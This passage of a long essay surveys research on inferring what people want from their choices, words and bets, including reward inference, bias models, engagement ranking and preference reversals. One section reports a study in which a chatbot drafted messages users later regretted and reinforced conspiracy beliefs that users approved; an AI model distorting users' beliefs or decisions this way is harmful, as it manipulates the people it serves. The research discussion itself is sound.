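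However, the network planned poorly. With an optimal demonstrator, replacing it with an exact planner raised the score from about 87% to 98%. When demonstrators made no random errors, the exact planner also beat the learned one for all five biased demonstrators, even though it wrongly assumed that they were optimal. With random errors added, the exact planner's score fell below 9% for two of the six demonstrators. Better networks should narrow the gap between learned and exact planners, and Shah and colleagues expected them to, so this part of the result reflects the tools of 2019 more than human wants.

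Their other finding doesn't depend on the tools in the same way. When they left out the assumption that the demonstrator was competent and gave the program no known rewards, its score dropped to roughly zero. The program's success had depended mostly on the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which the program could not have learned from the demonstrations.

### Predicting people is not enough

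In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He asks how we could then find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants, and thinks this problem would still be wide open.

He writes that "the error model isn't an afterthought", because a system can do better than a person only if it knows which of her acts are mistakes, and it has to learn this from the model of her errors. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of Ruth predicts that she will scroll until one o'clock and doesn't show whether she should.

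Comparing programs on how well they predict behaviour may not show which one has inferred useful rewards. Shah and colleagues' results illustrate this, though the paper doesn't present them that way. They tested how well their programs predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves on new maps, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. One version, trained with the competence assumption, predicted 62.8% of moves correctly, and planning with its inferred rewards obtained 86% of the possible reward. The same version without the assumption predicted 63.0% of moves correctly, but planning with its inferred rewards was slightly worse than collecting nothing.

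Christiano accepts that simple error models work well enough in narrow tasks such as driving, where people know what they are doing and their mistakes are close to random. He doubts that such models will work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that describing how people fall short of rationality is no easier than describing everything they do, because evolution shaped human decisions for reproduction, and there may be no good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. He thinks we may eventually learn from cognitive science that our question wasn't well defined.

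The rest of his argument concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't establish that last suggestion, which is about indeterminacy. He does establish that accuracy can't be the standard for an error model. A researcher could still judge error models by another standard, such as what Ruth says the next morning.

### How wrong can the model be?

No error model will be exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly right model leads to nearly right conclusions about what a person wants. Ruth's case is encouraging. An observer who sees her scroll on 73% of nights, and knows that scrolling is worth 5 to her and that β is 1, can calculate that a rested day is worth 4 to her when it is a day away. The observer's estimate of what the rested day is worth without the delay then depends on how steeply they think she discounts.

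| Observer's assumption about one day's delay | Inferred value of a rested day | What Ruth seems to want |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | 4 | To scroll |
| Divides the value by 1.5 | 6 | To sleep |
| Divides the value by 2 (correct) | 8 | To sleep |
| Divides the value by 3 | 12 | To sleep |

Getting the kind of bias right is enough here, even if the estimate of its strength is well off. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same in many of the simulations in *Human irrationality*. They used simulated people because checking an inference about what a real person wants requires already knowing how her biases affect what she does and says. They modified the standard equation for optimal planning to produce short-sighted, optimistic, loss-averse and other agents, then tried to infer each agent's rewards with various models. Treating a biased agent as merely noisy was sometimes so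 misleading that ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess would have worked better. One short-sighted agent went to a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far away to enter into its planning. Inference with the noisy model therefore rated the small reward as nearly as good as the larger one.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can help an observer who models it correctly. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars however much she cared about speed, so an observer couldn't infer how much she cared from what she did. A short-sighted driver started to overtake if she cared a lot about speed, and merged otherwise. With four possible reward functions, the program gave the true one a typical probability of about 50% after watching the short-sighted driver, and 25%, no better than a guess, after watching the far-sighted one. In all three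 environments they tried, most of the biases helped the observer at some strengths. To benefit, though, an observer needs a precise model of the bias, which nobody has for real people.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a guarantee that a nearly accurate model of human behaviour leads to nearly accurate inferred rewards, and first proved that there is none in general. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, they can take any set of recorded actions and construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. They do this by changing her tendencies only at the exact actions recorded, so that she is unusually likely to turn the wheel by 3.172 degrees but not by 3.171. They acknowledge that real people are not like this.

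They then ruled such cases out with a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, better chocolate won't turn her towards vanilla. Under this condition, improving the model lowers the limit on the error in the inferred rewards. The expected squared error is at most 2/*c* times the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds.

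The researchers tested this on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer from the steering where the pad was. Players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed skilled play put the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers made the program's model of the players more accurate, its error in locating the pad shrank steadily. But they could build an accurate model of the players' mistakes only because they already knew where the players were trying to land.

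### Discount rates and false beliefs

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues never show whether the log-concavity condition usually holds, and that they measure error by the distance between two sets of rewards, which can mislead. If all of Ruth's rewards are doubled, the distance is large even though what is best for her hasn't changed. Changing one reward from 0.01 to −0.01 adds very little distance, but it turns something she wants into something she would avoid. Skalse and Abate instead use measures that track how badly a system could do by the true rewards while pursuing the inferred ones.

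With these measures, they prove exactly how far a person's behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inferred rewards become unreliable. The standard models are perfect rationality, noisy rationality and the close relative of the latter in which the agent gives up some reward for variety. Each tolerates some kinds of misspecification, but even a mild error about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can make the inferred rewards very inaccurate.

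This could happen with discounting, because discounts compound. Suppose a woman multiplies the value of a reward by 0.995 for each month of delay, and is just willing to give up a pleasure worth 1 today for a benefit forty years away. Before discounting, the benefit must be worth about 11 to her. An observer who thinks she multiplies by 0.99 will infer that it is worth about 124. Over a single day, as in Ruth's case, the same error would hardly matter.

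Hong and colleagues' result is compatible with the one above, although it seems to support the opposite conclusion. They prove that an error in the discount factor changes the predicted behaviour by at most a fixed multiple of the error, but that multiple can be huge. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, their formula limits the divergence to 200. If Ruth did something 99% of the time and the model predicted 1%, the divergence would be only about 4.5, so a limit of 200 rules out almost nothing.

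It does much less harm to misjudge how noisy a person's choices are. In a model of this kind, behaviour depends only on the rewards multiplied by β, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If an observer assumes that β is 1 when it is really 2, the inferred rewards are all twice their true size. This only changes the units, so it matters only for comparisons between people.

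### Deciding which choices to trust

Most of this work concerned mazes and simple games. Companies now train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, usually with the noisy-rationality formula and a single β for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary instead. A second language model estimates the probability *D* that a bias influenced a particular choice, and β becomes

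β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *D*))).

θ is the threshold at which the system starts to discount a choice, and *k* sets how abruptly it does so. With *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with *D* = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and counts almost fully, while one with *D* = 0.8 gets only 0.05.

They tested the method on questions that tend to provoke known biases. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination, and most judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On a large set of such questions, a model trained on these choices with a fixed β gave the right answer about 1.7% of the time whatever the value of β, as one would expect if β only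 rescales the rewards. When β was adjusted for each choice, the model was right 67.6% of the time. The same language model scored 42.4% without this training.

This is a large improvement on heavily biased data, but the program needed labelled examples to tell mistakes from right answers. The judging model's verdicts were backwards for some kinds of bias, which is a small instance of the mirror-image problem. To correct this, the researchers checked the verdicts against 20 labelled examples of each kind and reversed them where necessary. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β on biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but showed almost no improvement on those where the judge did little better than chance.

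Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism, and reply that they only reinterpret choices in situations where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for the Linda problem, because hardly anyone who understands the point would stand by the wrong answer. It is less convincing for sunk costs, which they also cover. A woman who sits through a dull play because she paid for the ticket may be making a mistake, or she may dislike wasting things and be glad afterwards that she stayed. Psychologists can show that the price influenced her, but they can't show that she would prefer to ignore it.

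A different approach is to test the person. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model someone who learns from experience which of several options is best, but may misperceive the results. Suppose a man tries two bus routes, the first pleasant on 80% of trips and the second on 60%, but he mistakes half of his pleasant trips for bad ones. He will then choose exactly as an unbiased man would if the routes were pleasant 40% and 30% of the time. An observer who sees only his choices, and doesn't know how good the routes are, can never tell whether he is misperceiving good routes or correctly perceiving worse ones.

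Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can do better against confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad results more heavily the more firmly he expects good ones. The observer makes the person's favourite option fail several times in a row and watches what he does. An unbiased person gives the option up, while one with a strong enough bias hardly notices the failures and keeps choosing it. The test may not work on someone whose misperceptions don't depend on what he expects. The man who forgets half of his pleasant trips, for example, registers every bad trip correctly, so a run of them affects him as it would an unbiased person.

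Confirmation bias is worth detecting because it may not wear off. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier bias-aware methods treat a person's policy as fixed, and studies how to infer what she wants while she is still learning. Biechy and colleagues prove that someone with confirmation bias may stay with a worse option forever, whereas a beginner's mistakes disappear with practice.

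Few people would want an assistant to spoil their evenings to diagnose them, but one version of the test never overrides the person's choices. A deeper limitation is that the test depends on our knowing what counts as success. Suppose Ruth's friend fails to appear on five Fridays in a row and Ruth still stays up on the sixth. She is probably ignoring the evidence if all she wants is a conversation, but if she wants to be there in case her friend needs her, the five absences give her no reason to stop.

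### Mistakes about facts

Economists have faced the same problem in trying to tell when a person's choices are bad for her by her own standards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2008) for the view that people's mistakes are systematic and can be inferred from behaviour. This inference also requires an assumption about what people want, so Kőszegi and Rabin make one and then infer people's beliefs from their bets.

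A bet on a coin toss shows how such an assumption can work. After a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, a man would rather have £10 if the next toss is tails than £11 if it is heads. If he always prefers more money to less, and doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands, he must mistakenly think tails is more likely than heads. An observer can identify this error without judging whether the man's aims are sensible. The two assumptions about what he wants are normative, but they are much easier to accept than a general theory of which human choices are errors.

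The same method could help with Ruth. At eleven o'clock, someone could let her choose between a small prize if she is off her phone by a quarter past and the same prize if a coin lands heads. The prize would have to be too small to make her put the phone down. If she bets on herself, she thinks she will probably stop in time. If she has managed that on only one night in ten, she is wrong about what will happen when she opens the feed. An assistant could then treat many of her late nights as mistakes without deciding whether sleep matters more than scrolling, because she never meant to give up sleep to scroll.

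But Ruth may bet correctly that she will still be scrolling at 1 a.m., in which case she has no false belief for the assistant to correct. Her late night may then be a failure of self-control or exactly what she wanted, and the assistant can't tell which from her bets.

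## Can people settle the matter by saying what they want?

If neither Ruth's late nights nor her bets show whether she wants to scroll, her assistant could ask her. Her answers seem to provide information that her choices don't. She can explain why she stayed up, admit that last Tuesday was a mistake, and describe what she would want in an emergency that has never happened.

But answering a question is also behaviour. Her policy already includes her reply to every possible question, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. To learn what she wants from what she says, an observer has to assume something about how her wants lead to her words.

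### What a statement depends on

Suppose the assistant thinks Ruth is equally likely to prefer sleeping or scrolling at eleven on a Tuesday, and she says she would rather sleep. If it assumes that nine in ten people who prefer sleeping say so, and that one in ten people who prefer scrolling also say they prefer sleeping, it should be 90% sure that she wants to sleep. But going to bed early is respectable, so perhaps six in ten people who prefer scrolling would say they prefer sleeping. In that case, the assistant should be only 60% sure. If it instead assumed that nine in ten people say the opposite of what they want, it should be 90% sure that she wants to scroll.

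We dismiss the last assumption because we take people to be mostly sincere, as Lewis did with Karl. But Ruth must also know what she wants, and she may sincerely blame the phone when she really stays up to have time to herself. The assistant has to understand her wording too. "I want to be asleep by eleven" may or may not include Fridays, and may express a firm priority or a wish she would happily give up for a good film. The assistant must also assume that she had a view before it asked, rather than forming one to answer.

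These assumptions are easier to defend than a general theory of human error. If Ruth says she dislikes opera and never goes, her words and her choices support each other. But when they conflict, an observer has to decide which to believe.

### Testing words against choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent can better predict people's choices from their earlier choices or from their written instructions. They recruited 267 American adults online, who each made 13 choices between two lotteries. Participants then spent at least a minute writing an instruction for an AI agent on how to choose for them, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices of a similar kind. Two agents, both running on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict these new choices, one from the earlier choices and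 the other from the instruction. Each participant's bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, which could be an agent's, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

The agent given a participant's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, compared with 71% for the agent given the instruction and 65% for an agent given no information about the participant. The gap between the first two is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a choice per person. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instruction if they came from the harder problems or from those designed to provoke inconsistent choices. Two choices on easy problems weren't enough, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

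The problem seems to be how people write, since words can convey the information. Ellis and Huang had the language model describe each participant's preferences from the same 13 choices, and an agent using that description scored 73%. The model's descriptions were more than six times as long as the participants' own.

People whose choices don't follow a simple rule had the most trouble. In some problems, a participant chose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, and later between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40 (the prizes here are illustrative). The second problem only divides both chances by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice, anyone who takes the certain $30 should also take the 25% chance of $30, but many people switch to the 20% chance of $40. The two agents did about equally well for participants who never showed such a pattern. Each additional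 pattern lowered accuracy by about 4.1 points for the agent with the instruction and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices.

Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not clearly different from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

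All these scores use the 13 later choices as the correct answers. Suppose a man writes "always take the higher average payment", and then takes a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, which is worth $32 on average. By this test, his instruction describes him badly. He might say that the instruction was right and that he lost his nerve. If he loses his nerve every time, the agent that learns from his choices will predict this and score well for repeating his mistake. The experiment shows that choices predict similar choices in the same session slightly better than instructions do. It doesn't establish whether choices or words show what people really want. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preferences may be unclear where the two diverge, for example when people give too much weight to the present.

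An agent that has both a participant's choices and their instruction still has to weigh them. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4, another company's model, did so 49% of the time. Whether the agent followed the instruction therefore depended partly on which model was acting for the participant.

### When choices mislead

Economists have tried to say when choices are a poor guide. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from "normative" preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and list five conditions that make a gap between them more likely:

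- The choice is passive, as when an employee stays in whatever pension plan the employer picked.
- The options are complicated.
- The person has little experience of them.
- Someone else is marketing one of them.
- The costs and benefits come at different times.

The lottery experiment avoided most of these. Participants had to choose actively, nobody was selling them anything, and no option was pleasant at first but harmful later. On Ruth's feed, by contrast, the next video starts by itself, advertisers pay to hold her attention, and she doesn't feel tired until the morning. Her choices may therefore deserve less trust than the participants' did.

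Beshears and colleagues suggest that economists still use choices, but combine several kinds of evidence, including active decisions, choices made after long experience, and what people report. But they define normative preferences as a person's actual interests, which shifts the target some way from what she wants to what is good for her. The five conditions are signs that a choice may be misleading, but they don't show what the person would otherwise have wanted.

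The example of the guest and the bowl of chips comes from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. The paper works out mathematically how a guest's choices can mislead even a well-meaning host when an impulsive system and a reflective one share control of the guest's behaviour.

Each mouthful appeals to the impulsive system with probability *p*, and the guest then takes another without thinking. If it doesn't appeal, the reflective system decides whether to go on. The reflective system gets an average value *v* from each mouthful until it has had enough, and after each one there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Every mouthful also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the guest could be doing. On average,

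mouthfuls eaten = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each formula covers the mouthfuls that the reflective system wants, and the second covers those the guest eats afterwards on impulse. The table gives four examples with *W* = 1.

| Snack | *v* | *q* | *p* | Wanted | Eaten on impulse | Total eaten | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
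| Ordinary salad | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Better salad | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Chips | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Tastier chips | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

A host who only counts mouthfuls can't tell the last three snacks apart, although the guest benefits four times as much from the better salad as from the chips. If the host keeps replacing the chips with ones that are harder to resist but no tastier, the guest will eat more and benefit less. When *p* reaches five sixths, the guest eats ten mouthfuls and gets no net benefit. Beyond that, the reflective system predicts a loss and the guest stays away from the bowl. The host sees consumption rise steadily and then drop to zero, much as some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

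The host could find out a lot by asking the guest. But the model assumes from the start that only what the reflective system gets counts in the last column of the table. It uses the fact that chips appeal to the impulsive system, but not how much pleasure they give. If we counted that pleasure too, and it was worth more than 1 per chip, the three extra chips would be a gain, even though the guest would eat the same number.

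If the guest complains the next day about having eaten too much, there are no chips in sight by then, so the reflective system is bound to have more influence on the answer. The complaint therefore doesn't by itself confirm that the reflective system's preferences are the true ones. Ruth's plans on a Thursday and her choices on a Tuesday raised the same problem. Taking the calm answer as authoritative is often sensible, but it assumes what the answer was supposed to support.

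### Engagement and answers on social media

Social media platforms let researchers compare what people do with what they say on a large scale. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replying or lingering. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

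Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm ranks posts than when the newest come first. But users rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest posts (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the ratings). The political posts it chose expressed much more anger than the newest political posts, and users rated them 0.18 standard deviations lower. So at least for politics, the ranking that keeps people on the platform longer is not the one they say they want.

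Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty posts for each user according to that user's answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but almost entirely because they included fewer posts from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The answers may therefore reflect users' own bias, unless wanting to hear mostly from one's own side is a considered preference like any other. The pool was also small, and the algorithm had picked about half of it, so it may have contained few civil posts from the other side. The question's wording is ambiguous too, because a user who doesn't want "tweets like" a certain one may object to its author, topic or tone.

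A later study suggests that some of people's actions match their stated values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, and measured agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. Users' stated values agreed moderately with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but disagreed slightly with those X's algorithm promoted (−0.15).

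The posts that people liked or reposted also fitted their stated values, but the posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to something because it annoys them. Code that the company published in 2023 shows that its algorithm could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. This might explain why the feed departs from what users say they value, but Epstein and colleagues recorded only about 65 replies and haven't tested whether the weighting causes the mismatch. If this explanation is right, following, liking and reposting largely match what people say they value, and mainly their more reactive behaviour conflicts with it.

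Platforms could also make it easier for people to object. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models users who steer a recommender by turning down tempting videos, which is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead. In the model, a user doesn't have to look nearly as far ahead if she can signal disapproval without giving up the video, by pressing a button that takes a little effort and brings no other reward. Because of that effort, pressing the button is also better evidence than an effortless remark, though this still assumes that she presses it for the intended reason.

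### Approval now and judgement later

Companies that train chatbots often ask people to rate an answer as soon as they have read it. Several recent studies compared such ratings with what people felt or said later.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots that were more or less relationship-seeking, and had them talk for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, participants rated the more relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. After the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Participants never found these chatbots more helpful, but they felt sadder when their conversations with the chatbots ended. This resembles the split between wanting and liking that Sotala discusses.

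Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings overstate people's long-term approval. That seems right as a prediction, and it matters to anyone who trains a chatbot on first impressions. But participants rated each new conversation when it ended and never re-rated the first one. Their early and later ratings may both have been accurate, because the chatbots may have become less appealing over time. About half of the change also came from people coming to like the reserved chatbots more.

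Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked people to rate the same chatbot answer twice. Their browser extension collected one rating after the conversation and another about 44 hours later on average, when the user opened an email on a related subject. Trust ratings fell in 32 of 71 cases and rose in 8. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because only eight people took part and trust was the only one of the five qualities rated that showed a statistically significant change, and only barely.

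The participants' explanations are more useful. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described to her, and a colleague told her it had been repealed. She had presumably wanted a correct answer all along, and when she first rated the chatbot's answer, she wrongly believed she had got one. In such cases the later judgement clearly deserves more weight. It is harder to say which judgement to trust when a person has learned nothing new and simply feels differently, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't claim that either rating is correct.

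Later judgements can be mistaken too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or lead her to hand over personal decisions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got approving ratings more often than usual. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives, and many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But in about 50 others, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and most of them expressed no regret. If a user's later approval were enough to show that an answer had served her well, many of these conversations would count as good ones.

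### Evidence or permission

When Ruth tells the assistant to lock the feed at eleven, she gives it permission as well as describing what she wants, and the permission counts even if she is wrong about why she stays up. The assistant could therefore ask her which evidence to follow when her words and behaviour conflict. She might tell it to go by what she says in the daytime and ignore what she does at night.

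Most people would let her make that decision, and her decision gives the assistant a good reason to lock the feed on Tuesday. But it doesn't show that her daytime self is right about what she wants, because at eleven o'clock she may just as sincerely tell the assistant to open the feed again.

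## Are wants settled before anyone asks?

Ruth surely has views on some matters before her assistant asks about them. But suppose it asks how much she would pay for a month without the feed. She has never thought about this, so she has to work out an answer on the spot, and a slightly different question might have led her to a different answer.

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of reporting preferences they already had. The usual view is that a preference, like a body temperature, exists before anyone measures it, however inaccurately. On that view, Ruth's conflicting answers only leave her preference underdetermined. But if she constructed her preference while answering, there was no fact about it to report beforehand.

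Working something out on the spot doesn't make it indeterminate, though. Hardly anyone knows what 17 times 24 is before somebody asks, but every correct method gives 408. Ruth's want would be indeterminate if equally reasonable ways of asking led her to different answers and nothing made one of them right.

The psychologist Nick Chater goes much further than Slovic. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires. He thinks they improvise both from moment to moment, and seem consistent because they draw on memories of earlier improvisations, much as judges follow earlier cases. If so, a brain scan couldn't find the want behind Ruth's late nights, because there would only be a history of things she had said, felt and done. The experiments below only partly support his claim.

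### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students pairs of bets worth roughly the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

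Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They rated the strength of their preference at about 3 out of 4 whether or not their prices later contradicted it, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

Two further experiments changed the conditions. In one, students named the most they would pay for a bet. In the other, 14 students played the bets for real money. They made each decision three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the third.

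| Participants | Prices | Stakes | Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

*Each percentage is a share of the choices of that bet.*

If people were only careless, the figures in the last two columns would be closer. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and focuses more on the odds.

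*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, both bets were worth nine chips on average, and 87% of the people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work and designed experiments to remove them, but the reversals persisted.

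Preference reversals persist in recent work too. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, played one of each participant's preferred bets for real money and let people say that they were indifferent. A group that also kept a written record of the bets and their own earlier answers still chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher 19% of the time, more often than a group without records. However, reversal rates depend heavily on the bets, and *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* notes that rates above 50% come from specially designed pairs. The experiments show that preferences can reverse when two options are close, but they don't show that half of everyone's preferences are unstable.

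### Which answer was wrong?

In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to test whether one of the two answers is a mistake. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. The experimenters then offer her a choice between each bet and $5 in cash. If she takes the cash instead of the long shot, she overpriced the long shot. If she turns down the cash for the safe bet, she underpriced the safe bet. If she prefers the long shot to the cash and the cash to the safe bet, her choices are circular.

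Only 10% of the reversals involved such a circle, while overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds. So most people's choices were consistent with one another, but their prices didn't match those choices. Slovic warns that "overpricing" only describes how prices differ from choices and doesn't establish that the choices were true preferences, so the result may support learning from choices less than it first appears to.

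His road safety example makes it harder to dismiss the conflict as bad arithmetic. People compared two programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people look for a reason when they choose, and "it saves more lives" is a good one, whereas filling in a number makes them think about how much they would give up. Both seem sensible ways to think about road safety. A government trying to follow its citizens' preferences would choose a different programme depending on which question it asked.

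AI companies face a version of this problem when they train systems on people's comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers changed the wording of the question participants answered when comparing examples of behaviour. This shifted the answers towards the preference model the researchers were aiming for, such as one that credits the rewards collected during an example, or one that penalises departures from the best available action. The researchers assume that people have underlying judgements about rewards and translate them differently for different questions. If so, a company can learn the rewards more accurately by choosing wording that suits its algorithm. But if people have no such judgements, the choice of wording only makes their answers easier to fit to a model.

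### Random prices and switched photographs

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether irrelevant numbers could influence how much people value goods. In one experiment (also described in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*), they showed postgraduate business students products worth between $10 and $100, such as wine, chocolates and computer equipment. The students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay for it. For every product, students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered, on average, more than twice as much as those in the bottom fifth.

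Yet students with high and low numbers alike offered more for the better of two wines. An economist who saw only these offers would find sensible demand curves and infer stable preferences, even though the students had made up the general level of their prices and then stuck to it. Ariely and colleagues conclude that experience with a good doesn't weaken the effect and that market forces don't necessarily do so either.

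Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis later tried the same manipulation but found only very small effects on ordinary goods and none on lotteries (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, 2012), so it would be rash to assume that a random number can double what someone will pay. What someone will pay for a bottle of wine is also a poor test of whether her wants are settled, because she may know exactly how much she likes the wine and be unsure only about what it costs elsewhere.

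A more troubling experiment in the *Tom Sawyer* paper used an experience with no usual price, a professor's poetry reading. Some students first considered whether they would pay to listen, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. The first group then offered money for the reading, while the second asked for money to sit through it. The question influenced whether they saw the reading as a treat or a chore.

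In experiments on choice blindness, people defend choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the switches and gave fluent reasons for the choice, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Hall, Johansson and colleagues later switched the jams and teas that shoppers had chosen at a supermarket tasting stand, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

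The original choices may still have had a basis. A shopper may have liked the first jam better and paid little attention the second time. But the results weaken what people say about their reasons as evidence, because the explanations sounded much the same whether people were explaining a choice they had made or one they hadn't. If Ruth says she stayed up because she needed time to herself, she may be remembering her reason or inventing a plausible one.

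A further study, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), found that people who had accepted a switched face were more likely to prefer it when they chose again. So even a false belief about what someone chose can influence what they want next. *Constructive Alignment* reports a similar pattern in the wider literature, where people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. An assistant that tells someone what it guesses she wants may therefore lead her to want it.

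### Can practice uncover a preference?

Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversals, later wrote the best-known defence of stable preferences in economics. His 1996 essay on what he called the discovered preference hypothesis proposed that people have consistent preferences but need practice to find them. In his account, someone facing an unfamiliar task acts on impulse. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, her choices come to reflect what she really wants, and eventually take account of how others will behave.

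This is plausible for many things. A person who moves to a new city may try a different route to work every day for a fortnight, then take the same one for years because she has learned which she likes. It also fits some evidence on bets. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

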